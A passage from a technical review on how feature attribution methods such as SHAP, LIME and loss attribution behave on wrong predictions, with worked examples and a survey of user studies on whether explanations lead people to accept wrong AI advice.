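When image and text were ranked together, attributions were usually slightly more faithful for wrong answers than for correct ones. All eight methods explain the same responses, so the comparisons are not independent, but they show no general drop in faithfulness for wrong answers.

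The image-only deletion test is the exception. The rankings of image patches may be worse for wrong answers, or wrong answers may depend on the image more diffusely, so that no ranking could make the likelihood fall quickly. The second explanation probably accounts for part of the gap, because ReAGent, one of the weakest methods, had a gap more than half as large as VTRACE's. The comparison has no baseline that removes patches in random order, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

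The answer also depends on the test, since Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One test checks only whether the scores add up to the right total. Exact SHAP scores always do, so this test cannot reveal a difference between them on right and wrong predictions.

Some tests also depend on the model's confidence. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) explains image classifiers with short phrases such as "wetland habitat" instead of feature scores. It measures how much the predicted class's score rises when the network's internal representation of the image is shifted towards the phrase. For all five classifiers, the method scored higher on 100 misclassified images than on a general sample of 1,000. For one classifier, it averaged 0.069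 on the misclassified images and 0.049 on the general sample.

Their second measure rose much more, but it converts the predicted class's lead $m$ into a confidence value with an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope is 0.25 at a lead of 0 and about 0.018 at a lead of 4, so the same small shift in the lead changes the confidence value about 14 times as much for a borderline prediction as for a confident one. For one classifier, part of the measure more than tripled on misclassified images even for randomly chosen phrases.

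Attribution methods can still score quite differently on misclassified instances. *PhaseWin* (2026) evaluates attributions of wrong predictions on ImageNet photographs. For one classifier, the deletion score was 0.112 for plain gradients and 0.060 for a method that runs the model on randomly masked copies of the image.

Attributions can also stay faithful when a whole model gets worse. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) degraded image classifiers by adding noise to their weights or training them with up to 30% wrong labels. The faithfulness scores of the explanations barely changed.

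### Stability across training runs

Fel and colleagues also compared explanations of the same image from different networks. They trained five networks of similar accuracy, each on a different 80% of the data, and measured how much two networks' rankings of the pixels differed. They separated the pairs in which both networks were right from those in which exactly one was. Their score is 0 if the size of the difference does not distinguish the two kinds of pair and 1 if it distinguishes them perfectly.

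On a collection of small photographs, the score was 0.64 for Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image using a network's later layers, but only 0.15 for plain gradients. Grad-CAM's explanations therefore differed noticeably more when one network was wrong than when both were right. But when only one network is right, the two have predicted different classes, so their explanations should differ if each explains its own network's prediction. Fel and colleagues count a large difference as a good result. They also left out pairs in which both networks were wrong, which might have shown whether two explanations of the same error agree.

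Attributions can be unstable on correct predictions too. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that attributions from separate training runs generally agreed poorly, even though the models made the same prediction on the vast majority of inputs. On tabular data, Amparore and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP were about as repeatable for incorrect predictions as for correct ones. The results of Vascotto and colleagues don't settle whether attributions are less reliable on errors, because they concern disagreement between models, and models can make the same wrong prediction.

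### Uncertainty as a guide to explanation quality

An analyst often has to judge an explanation before knowing whether the prediction is right. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model having learned too little about a region of the input space, not from noise in the outcome.

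Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether epistemic uncertainty predicts the stability of attributions on tabular data. For random forests, they measured this uncertainty as the variance of the individual trees' predictions. They added ten levels of noise to 500 test instances per dataset and compared the SHAP feature rankings before and after using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. They called an explanation stable if $\tau$ was at least 0.7, meaning at least 85% of the pairs kept their order.

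The table shows the results of keeping only the less uncertain half of the cases. The middle column follows from the reported precision and recall.

| Dataset | Stable explanations, all cases | Stable explanations, less uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |

On two datasets, uncertainty was therefore an excellent guide to which explanations were stable, and on the third it was a modest one. Filtering by uncertainty also discards about 40% of the stable explanations, and it does not always help. For LIME explanations of a neural network on the wine data, keeping the less uncertain half slightly lowered the average $\tau$, from 0.747 to 0.725.

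This measure of uncertainty is also hard to separate from ordinary low confidence. If every tree votes 0 or 1 and a share $p$ votes 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the trees are evenly split and 0.0475 when 95% of them agree. The trees in this study did not always vote exactly 0 or 1, but the variance would still tend to be highest near the decision boundary.

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful as well as less stable, but their evidence on faithfulness is weaker. When they set the features with the largest SHAP scores to typical values, the output moved further for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. That can happen even when the explanations are equally accurate. Suppose a model adds two terms, each with a typical value of 0. The terms are 2 and 2 for a confident prediction, and 0.2 and 0.2 for an uncertain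 one. SHAP gets both exactly right, but removing one feature moves the output by 2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The squared change, which the study uses, is 100 times as large in the first case. A fairer test would compare each change with the change the scores imply.

Another experiment added features of pure noise to the data and retrained the models. SHAP gave these features a larger share of the total score when the prediction was uncertain. This is a useful warning about the prediction, but it doesn't necessarily mean the attribution is wrong, because a model can learn to use noise and a faithful attribution must reflect that.

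### Separating the error from low confidence

None of these studies compares right and wrong predictions made with the same confidence, so low confidence could explain much of what they found. For example, suppose stability depends only on confidence, and a model makes 1,000 predictions.

| Predictions | Right | Wrong | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 760 | 40 | 0.9 |
| Unsure | 120 | 80 | 0.6 |

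Average stability is 0.86 for correct predictions and 0.70 for wrong ones, but within each row it is the same for both. The overall gap arises because two thirds of the errors are low-confidence predictions, which have less stable attributions.

A better study would match each wrong prediction with a right one from the same model that has a similar lead over the runner-up class and a similar number of close neighbours in the training data. It would explain the predicted class each time, recheck the labels, and use a measure of faithfulness that does not grow with the size of the output. The data from Kelly and colleagues could be used for a first step because all 15 of their classifiers were given the same photographs. For a single photograph, the pixel sets of a right and a wrong classifier with similar confidence could be compared.

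SHAP, LIME and gradients do not use the observed outcome, so the error itself could not cause a difference in reliability that remained after all this matching. Such a difference would mean that errors indicate something about a region that confidence and the number of neighbours do not, for instance that the model is overconfident there. An analyst would then have reason to doubt the attributions of similar instances too, including those the model got right.

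For regression, the evidence is thinner still. None of the comparisons above concerns extreme residuals, and the closest result is the preliminary finding by Lucic and colleagues that LIME ranked similar features highest for large and small errors. There is also reason to expect a weaker link than in classification when the outcome is noisy. Suppose the model's own errors have a standard deviation of 3 and the noise in the outcome has one of 4, with both independent and normally distributed around zero. The model's expected share of any residual is then

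$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+4^2}=0.36.$$

For a residual of −10, the model predicted 3.6 too much on average, and the other 6.4 was noise, which does not affect the attribution. A study of high-residual instances would therefore need simulated data, or repeated observations with the same feature values, to separate model error from noise before comparing attributions.

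## Can the error itself be attributed to features?

An attribution can be faithful and stable without explaining why the prediction was wrong. Lucic and colleagues used LIME to pick the five most important features for each of 12,239 monthly sales forecasts, then compared the forecasts with large errors to the rest. Each feature took up nearly the same share of the top-five places in both groups.

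| Feature | Large errors | Reasonable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising costs | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Contract hours | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| Number of transactions | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Floor surface | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Headcount | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Month | 10.9% | 9.4% |

The figures for all 45 features add up to about 100%, so they must be shares of the top-five places. If they were percentages of forecasts with the feature in the top five, as the paper describes them, they would add up to 500%. Advertising costs were therefore in the top five for about 94% of forecasts in both groups. The month differed most between the groups, ranking in the top five for about 55% of forecasts with large errors and 47% of the others.

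This comparison ignores the signs and sizes of the scores, which might have differed more. But when Lucic and colleagues tried out questions about errors on staff at the retailer, LIME explanations confused the staff. LIME explains the prediction, so an analyst who wants to explain the error has to apply it to a different quantity.

### Attributing the residual

Applying SHAP to the residual gives the prediction's scores with their signs reversed. In the worked example, the observed value is 9 and the four predictions are 10, 16, 8 and 14. The residual is therefore −1 with neither feature known, −7 with only feature 1 known, +1 with only feature 2 known, and −5 with both known. Its SHAP scores are −6 for feature 1 and +2 for feature 2. SHAP uses only the differences between these residuals, and the observed value cancels out of every difference, so an observed value of 900 would give the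 same scores.

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, prove that Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients all ignore the observed value. For LIME, subtracting the observed value from every model output changes only the surrogate's intercept, not its coefficients. They also tested two instances with identical features but observed values of +1 and −1. The model predicted 0 for both, which was too low for the first and too high for the second. All three methods gave both instances the same scores.

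### Attributing the squared error

The observed value no longer cancels out if the analyst squares the error before attributing it. In the worked example, the squared error is 1 with neither feature known, 49 with only feature 1 known, 1 with only feature 2 known, and 25 with both known.

| Order | Step for feature 1 | Step for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 49 − 1 = +48 | 25 − 49 = −24 |
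| 2, then 1 | 25 − 1 = +24 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Average (loss attribution) | +36 | −12 |

The scores add up to +24, the rise in squared error from 1 to 25. Feature 1 moved the prediction away from the observed value, while feature 2 moved it closer.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that withhold features from a model, calls this approach LossSHAP. It negates the loss, so a positive score means the feature made the prediction more accurate. The scores here would then be −36 and +12. Averaging such local scores over a dataset gives a global measure called SAGE, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) interprets as each feature's mean contribution to the loss.

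The next table changes only the observed value. The prediction is 14 in every row, and its SHAP scores are always +6 and −2.

| Observed value | Squared error of the average prediction | Squared error of the final prediction | Loss score of feature 1 | Loss score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 25 | +36 | −12 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 16 | 0 | −24 | +8 |
| 20 | 100 | 36 | −96 | +32 |

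In every row, the loss scores are a multiple of the SHAP scores. This always happens with squared error when the features do not interact in the model:

$$\phi_i^{\text{loss}}=\phi_i\,\big[(f(x)-y)+(\mathbb{E}[f(X)]-y)\big].$$

The bracket adds the error of the final prediction to the error of the average prediction, and is the same for every feature. For an observed value of 9, it is 5 + 1 = 6, so SHAP values of +6 and −2 become loss attributions of +36 and −12. In such a model, loss attribution shows which features reduced the loss and which increased it, but it ranks them by size in the same order as SHAP.

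Interactions can change the ranking. In the earlier variant where the model predicts 18 with both features known, feature 2 has a SHAP score of zero, but its loss score is +16 if the observed value is 9. When feature 1 is unknown, adding feature 2 lowers the prediction from 10 to 8 and leaves the squared error at 1. When feature 1 is known, adding feature 2 raises the prediction from 16 to 18 and increases the squared error from 49 to 81.

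The results also depend on the error measure. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) defines "accuracy contributions" with absolute error, where a positive score again means the feature helped. In the worked example, the absolute errors are 1, 7, 1 and 5, so feature 1 scores −5 and feature 2 scores +1. Feature 1's score is now five times as large in magnitude as feature 2's, instead of three times.

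### What happens to the error of the average prediction?

Loss attribution explains only how the error differs from that of the average prediction. If the observed value is 12, an average prediction of 10 is 2 too low and a final prediction of 14 is 2 too high. Both features' loss scores are zero, even though the final prediction is wrong.

This can be a problem for high-residual instances, because an extreme outcome is often far from the average prediction too. Suppose the observed value is 30. The average prediction is 20 too low and the final one is 16 too low, so the squared error falls from 400 to 256. The loss scores are −216 and +72, which add up to −144. They correctly show that the features together improved the prediction, but they do not explain the remaining error of 16. Only feature 2 has a positive score, and without its effect the prediction would still have been 14 too low.

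### Averaging the loss instead of the predictions

The calculations so far average the predictions over the background data and then square the error. An analyst could instead square the error for each background row and then average the squared errors, which gives different scores. Suppose the two features in the linear version of the worked example are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 in the background data. Their weights are 3 and 1, so they contribute variances of 36 and 4 to the prediction.

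| Features known | Squared error of the average prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 + 36 + 4 = 41 |
| Only feature 1 | 49 | 49 + 4 = 53 |
| Only feature 2 | 1 | 1 + 36 = 37 |
| Both | 25 | 25 |
| **Score of feature 1** | **+36** | **0** |
| **Score of feature 2** | **−12** | **−16** |

Feature 1 gets most of the blame if we average the predictions before computing the squared error, and none if we average the squared errors. The second definition also gives a feature credit for removing uncertainty, and for feature 1 this credit of 36 exactly cancels the harm. The two definitions also measure the change in error from different starting points. The final squared error of 25 is much higher than the squared error of the average prediction, but lower than 41, the average squared error from using other rows' features. If an analyst wants to know what moved this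 prediction away from the observed value, the first definition gives a more direct answer.

Sarpong and Commey trace many attribution failures to choices that papers leave unstated. A loss attribution involves at least three such choices: the loss function, the sign convention and the order of averaging.

*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) averages the loss and also gives the observed outcome its own score. Suppose the model's average squared error is 4 for instances with the same feature values, and the observed outcome gives a squared error of 25. If the outcome is revealed last, it gets 25 − 4 = +21 for that step. A high score for the outcome and a total of zero or less for the features suggest that something outside the data caused the error. This helps identify errors caused by recording mistakes or missing features, which the other versions have to attribute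 to the recorded features. But an analyst needs a good estimate of the average error for instances with the same feature values, which is hard to get where data are sparse.

### Loss attributions for a mortality model

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tested whether loss attributions could reveal a known data error. They trained a gradient-boosted model on US health surveys for 1999–2008 to predict deaths, and tested it on surveys for 2009–2014. In the last two rounds of the test data, they converted people's weights from kilograms to pounds, so the model treated someone who weighed 70 kilograms as weighing 154 kilograms.

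Ordinary attributions for weight had a similar overall pattern in the training and test data, and the error would have been hard to spot without colouring the points by survey round. The loss attributions made the error much clearer for people who had died. The model associated higher weight with a lower risk of death, so the inflated weights led it to misclassify many of these people, and weight received large positive loss attributions.

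For people who had survived, the loss attributions did not clearly reveal the problem. Their weights were just as wrong, but the inflated values made the model more confident in the correct answer. A corrupted feature value can therefore lower the loss.

Chen and colleagues also looked at the data without the simulated error and found that blood lead raised the loss much more for some people in the test set than in the training set. To check this, they hid blood lead for the 10 most extreme cases in each set, and doing so affected the loss more in the test set. This check can confirm that the scores identified a real effect on the loss, but it can't show how common the effect was because it covered only the most extreme cases.

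A broader ablation test hid features in order of their scores and measured the model's average loss. Hiding features with positive loss scores lowered the loss. Hiding features by their ordinary attributions raised it, whether the positive or negative scores came first, and hiding features with negative loss scores raised it far more.

These results show that the loss scores measured what they were meant to. An ordinary score can't indicate whether hiding a feature will help, because hiding a feature that raised the prediction improves it if it was too high and worsens it if it was too low. But the test can't be used to improve new predictions, because Chen and colleagues needed to know who had died before they could compute which features to hide.

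DeepSHAP compares each person with one background row at a time and then averages the scores, so it corresponds to averaging the loss. It ran about 100 times as fast as LIME and two methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling.

### Blame without a fault in the model

A positive loss score does not necessarily mean that the model uses a feature wrongly. In the worked example, for instance, if the observed value of 9 was a typing error for 14, correcting it changes the loss score of feature 1 from +36 (harmful) to −24 (helpful), even though the model stays the same.

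If unrecorded damp lowered the price by 5, the model may be exactly right that feature 1 adds 6 to the price. Feature 1 still gets a loss score of +36, because the prediction would happen to be closer to 9 without it. Reducing the model's reliance on feature 1 would make its predictions worse for every apartment without damp. Random noise in the outcome can have the same effect on the score as unrecorded damp.

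Idé and Abe accept that the observed value may be noisy, but argue that no method can sensibly attribute an error if that value is wrong by far more than the expected noise. Analysts should therefore check the record before attributing the error.

### Correcting the inputs

Idé and Abe propose a different calculation, likelihood compensation. It looks for a small correction $\delta$ to the instance's features that would bring the model's prediction close to the observed value, by minimising

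$$\frac{\big[y-f(x+\delta)\big]^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2+\nu\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

The first term is the error that remains after the correction, relative to the model's typical squared error $\sigma^2(x)$ on similar instances. The other terms penalise large corrections, and the last one also favours changing only a few features. Each feature's score is its correction. The method can work without the training data, which suits companies that buy a prediction system from a vendor.

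In the linear version of the worked example, the smallest correction (by its sum of squares) that removes the error lowers feature 1 by 1.5 units and feature 2 by 0.5, which reduces the prediction by 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5. If the observed value had been 19 instead of 9, feature 1 would have to rise by 1.5 and feature 2 by 0.5. The scores therefore depend on the outcome, as Idé and Abe intended, and in their test only this method distinguished the observed values of +1 and −1.

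For a linear model, however, the corrections are always in the same ratio as the weights, here three to one. The observed value affects only their direction and overall size. Feature 2 is also assigned part of the error, although it brought the prediction closer to 9. Likelihood compensation finds the inputs that could most easily have produced the observed outcome, which may help find a faulty sensor. Idé and Abe report favourable feedback from experts who used it on a building's energy consumption.

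### Ranges that would give a reasonable prediction

Lucic and colleagues also explain an error by changing the inputs, but they report ranges instead of a single correction. Their method is called Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions, or MC-BRP. For a forecast with a large error by their outlier rule, it works as follows:

1. LIME selects the five most important features.
2. For each of these features, the algorithm finds the usual range of values among well-predicted instances, applying the same outlier rule at both ends.
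3. It makes 10,000 copies of the instance for each feature, replacing that feature with a random value from its usual range and leaving the others unchanged.
4. It runs the model on each copy and keeps the copy if the new prediction is close enough to the observed sales that the error no longer counts as large.
5. For each feature, it reports a "reasonable range", which is the mean of the kept values plus or minus one standard deviation. It also reports a trend, based on the correlation between the feature and the new predictions.

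Each feature's range presumably comes only from the copies in which that feature was replaced. If the ranges came from all the kept copies, at most one of the five original values could fall outside its range, but in the paper's example all five do.

| Feature | Store's value | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| Contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140–6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290–15,322 |
| Number of transactions | 97,332 | 51,219–75,600 |
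| Headcount | 226 | 95–153 |
| Floor surface | 2,014 | 972–1,725 |

Sales tend to increase with each feature. A reader can conclude that this store's values were unusually high and that lower values would have reduced the forecast. But large stores probably have high values for all five features, so the table may contain one finding rather than five. Large stores also sell more, which makes large absolute errors more likely even if the percentage error is ordinary.

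The algorithm assumes that large errors occur because of feature values that were uncommon in the training data. Lučić (2022) states this assumption directly in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, a thesis that includes the study. To check it, Lucic and colleagues generated explanations for the whole test set. All five features were outside their reasonable ranges in 48% of the forecasts with large errors and in 24% of the others.

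This check supports only a fairly weak link between unusual values and errors. About 4% of the forecasts had large errors, so 1,000 forecasts would include 40 large errors, 19 of them with all five features out of range. About 230 reasonable forecasts would also have all five out of range, so only about one in 13 forecasts with this pattern would have a large error. The check also does not compare the values with the training data, because the usual ranges come from well-predicted instances in the test set.

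### A new input with the old outcome

MC-BRP changes the store's features but keeps its observed sales fixed. For example, it may test what the model would have predicted if the store had spent 12,000 on advertising instead of 18,161, but it compares that prediction with the store's sales at 18,161. A store that spent less might also have sold less. The reasonable ranges therefore show which inputs would move the prediction towards the observed sales, not where the model is accurate.

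They can even recommend an unusual value. In the linear version of the worked example, suppose that the limit for an acceptable error is 3.5 and that both features usually lie within 4 units of their averages. Feature 1 is 2 units above its average. If MC-BRP samples the usual range evenly, its reasonable range for feature 1 would be about −0.3 to 1.0, which seems sensible. Feature 2 is 2 units below its average. Changing it alone gives an acceptable prediction only if it is at least 3.5 units below, so its reasonable range would be about −3.9 to −3.6. A user would conclude that feature 2 is too high, although it is already below average and the "reasonable" values are rarer than the actual one.

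Loss attribution avoids this problem because it does not suggest new values for the instance. It also holds the outcome fixed, but only to measure how each known feature changed the error. Correlated features can still distort its scores, as they do ordinary SHAP scores.

### A user study with 75 participants

Lucic and colleagues tested MC-BRP on 75 people from Ahold Delhaize and the University of Amsterdam. All of them saw a plot of predicted against actual sales, and the 44 in the treatment group also saw MC-BRP explanations. The other 31 were the control group.

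The treatment group answered three objective questions. Two gave the input values and the explanation and asked whether the forecast would have a large error, and 37 of the 44 participants (84.1%) answered each correctly. The third asked how to change the inputs to get a reasonable prediction, and 33 (75.0%) answered correctly. The average across the three questions was 81.1%.

These results show that most participants could read the explanations, but not that they understood the model. Participants could have answered the first two questions just by checking whether the values were inside the listed ranges, and guessing would give the right answer to each half the time. The control group did not answer the objective questions, because those questions would have made little sense without an explanation.

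Among both the retailer's staff and the university researchers, participants who saw the explanations agreed significantly more with the statement that they understood why the model makes large errors. The explanations made no significant difference to trust in the model, willingness to support its use, or the belief that it mostly gives reasonable outputs.

Lucic and colleagues recruited the treatment group first and the control group later, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the explanations, although their initial attitudes did not differ significantly. The study did not compare the explanations with an alternative, and a simple list of the store's unusual values might have worked just as well. It also did not include errors whose causes were known, so it could not test whether participants who felt they understood an error were right about its cause.

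### Explaining errors before the outcome is known

LossSHAP, likelihood compensation and MC-BRP all need the observed outcome, so an analyst can use them to help explain a forecast that has already failed, but not to warn a store manager that next month's forecast may fail.

One way around this is to average the loss over the instance's likely outcomes, which is how *Explaining by Removing* describes a method called INVASE. The result shows which features should reduce the error on average, given an estimate of how outcomes vary. If that estimate comes from the same faulty model, though, it may miss the error the analyst is worried about.

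### Other ways to trace an error

In *PhaseWin*, "failure attribution" means explaining the wrong class an image classifier predicted. This attributes the prediction rather than the error, and it does not show why the classifier preferred that class to the correct one.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) does address that preference in language models. It attributes the model's preference for an incorrect token (a word or part of a word) to parts of the input, which resembles subtracting the scores for the true class from those for the predicted class. On three of its four benchmarks, the input attributions alone showed signs of what had gone wrong in most failures. On the fourth, a set of mathematics problems, many failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the model's internal states. Signs in an attribution are useful clues, but they don't prove that changing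 the highlighted input would correct the answer.

Errors can also come from the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) first finds the training images that contributed most to a wrong prediction, then highlights the regions that matter most in those images. In a test on small photographs, inserting the highest-scoring 20% of a training image lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while inserting a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The highlighted regions therefore affect the loss, but this is weaker evidence than showing that removing them corrects a misclassification. Such a method could find a mislabelled training example that caused an error, which attribution to the instance's own features cannot do.

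An analyst who has many errors to explain can look for a pattern in them instead of attributing each one separately. *Structured Extrema Errors in Classical Surrogates for Viscous Burgers* (2026) does this for a model that approximates an equation of fluid flow. It fits a linear regression to about 2.6 million residuals, using properties of the predicted flow as inputs. The curvature of the predicted flow explained more of the variation than any other single property, while the slope of the flow explained almost none.

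A similar regression on held-out houses could test whether the forest generally undervalues large lots in Ames, which a loss attribution for one house cannot do.

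## Do explanations of wrong predictions mislead the people who read them?

The SHAP scores of +6 and −2 in the worked example are faithful, but seeing them may make a buyer more likely to believe the wrong prediction of 14. An unfaithful attribution, such as a LIME score with the wrong sign, misleads the buyer about how the model works, even when the prediction is right.

Researchers measure persuasion by showing people wrong predictions with and without explanations and counting how often they accept the predictions. They test whether people misunderstand the model by asking them to predict what it will do. The user studies of MC-BRP and the radial tour used neither method.

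### Accepting wrong predictions

A fair test compares how people respond to the same wrong predictions with and without an explanation. It also needs results for correct predictions, because an explanation may simply make people more likely to accept any advice.

Explanations of wrong predictions seem to have misled people in an experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and chose again. One group saw no explanation. The other groups saw how much each feature mattered, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a written description.

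When the suggestion contradicted their first choice, participants switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Compared with no explanation, bar charts multiplied the odds of switching by about 5 and written descriptions by about 6.5. Highlighting had no significant effect. The extra switching did not always go in the right direction:

| Explanation and participants | Switched to a right suggestion | Switched to a wrong suggestion |
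|---|---|---|
| Written, no prior experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Written, prior experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, prior experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Spillner and colleagues did not run statistical tests on these subgroups. They also ran the experiment in two rounds with different AIs. In the first round, which included the groups that saw highlighting or no explanation, they fixed the suggestions in advance and derived feature scores from them. In the second, they used a trained model's suggestions and explained them with SHAP. Some of the apparent difference between formats may therefore come from the different AIs.

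In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) found no clear sign that explanations helped or hurt people who were given wrong advice. Students played recruiters and judged whether 16 job applicants were suitable, with advice from a fictional screening program that was wrong a quarter of the time. In two experiments, some participants saw heatmaps of the words that supposedly mattered most. In a third, some saw charts of how fully the applicant met each criterion, which are not strictly attributions. The odds ratios in the table compare explained with unexplained wrong advice. A value above 1 means that participants with explanations made more correct decisions.

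| Explanation | Participants | Correct without any advice | Correct with wrong advice | Odds ratio for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per résumé | 328 | 70.6% | 61.1% | 1.26 |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 143 | 72.7% | 62.1% | 0.75 |
| Charts | 320 | 72.0% | 63.0% | 1.07 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. None of the odds ratios differs significantly from 1, but the experiments could have missed a moderate effect. For a typical participant and résumé in the first experiment, the estimate is a rise from 59% to 65% correct, with a margin of error from about 58% to 71%. The charts made participants more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but not when it was right.

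Highlighting also made no notable difference in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where tutors and crowd workers made decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions led both groups into errors, with or without an explanation.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians choosing antidepressants scored 0.262 for accuracy when they saw wrong recommendations with feature-based explanations, compared with 0.357 when they saw no recommendation. The wrong recommendation, rather than the explanation, could account for much of that drop. A fairer test of the explanations would compare these clinicians with others who saw the same wrong recommendation without an explanation.

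Explanations can also help people reject a wrong prediction. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) had 4,302 crowd workers classify sentences from radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some saw an AI prediction, and some also saw the words it was based on. At least three people judged each sentence in each condition, and the researchers scored the majority verdict. On sentences that both the AI and an unaided majority got wrong, the majority verdict was right 25% of the time when people saw only the prediction and 50% when they also saw the explanation. Where the unaided majority was wrong but the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 76.4% to 88.9%.

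This is the most encouraging result, but it leaves out the cases people would have got right on their own, where a wrong AI can do the most damage. These cases made up 864 of the 1,048 verdicts. Genc and colleagues report only a combined figure for right and wrong predictions in these cases, and explanations made no significant difference to it.

Free-text explanations by language models have also had mixed effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice. In a skin-lesion study covered by DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), lay people's accuracy dropped by 21.1% with the explanations, compared with 14.6% without them.

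### Can the reader check the answer?

Effort may explain these mixed results. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues noticed that many experiments used tasks so easy that people could do them unaided, or so hard that the explanation was as difficult to follow as the task. On this view, an explanation helps only if checking it takes less work than finding the answer.

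Attributions often fail that test. A buyer who learns that floor area added €10,000 to a predicted price still doesn't know what the apartment is worth. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they used feature scores to work out what a model would predict. Those who saw positive and negative scores all ended up adding the bars or roughly counting them. This is a sensible way to recover the model's answer, but it works just as well when that answer is wrong.

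Many people don't try to check the AI's explanations at all. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation didn't follow the instruction. But that case was the easiest in the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them.

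Knowing the subject seems to help people recognize an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI showed only a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. Tutors also did better when the explanation included highlighting, but not when it was only written reasoning. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (2023), participants rated explanations of a faulty system less helpful in a familiar domain than in an unfamiliar one. This suggests they noticed something was wrong, but the ratings don't show whether they would have rejected the system's advice.

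None of these experiments varied only the effort of checking. Cecil and colleagues came closest by removing the time limit, and the heatmaps still made no significant difference.

### Does the explanation expose a bad reason?

Genc and colleagues suggest instead that people doubted the AI when some of its wrong predictions came with odd reasons, and then reconsidered their own view. Those reasons included the words "left" and "canal" as signs of an abnormality. This account fits the improvement from 25% to 50%, but they did not test it directly. A test would pair equally wrong predictions with plausible and implausible reasons and compare how often people accept the predictions.

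The charts in the study by Cecil and colleagues should have made some errors easy to spot. For example, if an applicant meets every criterion, every bar is green, so a rating of "unsuitable" contradicts the chart. Participants were still no better at rejecting wrong advice with the charts, so a visible contradiction may not be enough to make people reject it.

Many wrong predictions also have perfectly sensible reasons. For the apartment with unrecorded damp, nothing in the attribution would make a buyer suspicious.

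### Does an explanation make the model look competent?

People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people who classified prices using AI advice, with or without local feature explanations. They measured how often participants abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation.

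They found that greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer of these harmful switches. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more harmful switches. If these effects roughly cancel out, that could explain why some experiments show no overall change.

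Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but not the participants' trust or sense of responsibility, so their data fit this account but don't prove that trust caused the switches. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, bar charts and written descriptions persuaded people more than highlighting did, although all three conveyed the same kind of information. This is a further hint, but the AI also changed between rounds, which weakens the comparison. A placebo explanation with no useful content would test this more directly, but none of these experiments included one.

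### Showing uncertainty, ranges and alternatives

If ordinary attributions don't help people spot errors, a different presentation might, and the simplest is to show the model's confidence. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023), a review, describes an experiment in which people who saw feature attributions performed no better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. According to the review, such explanations only made people more likely to adopt the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct.

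The AI's confidence might also indicate when an explanation is worth reading, but the evidence from Genc and colleagues is contradictory. They conclude that explanations help more when the AI is confident, yet their regression table shows a significant benefit for low-confidence predictions and almost none for high-confidence ones. Either the table's labels or the conclusion must be wrong.

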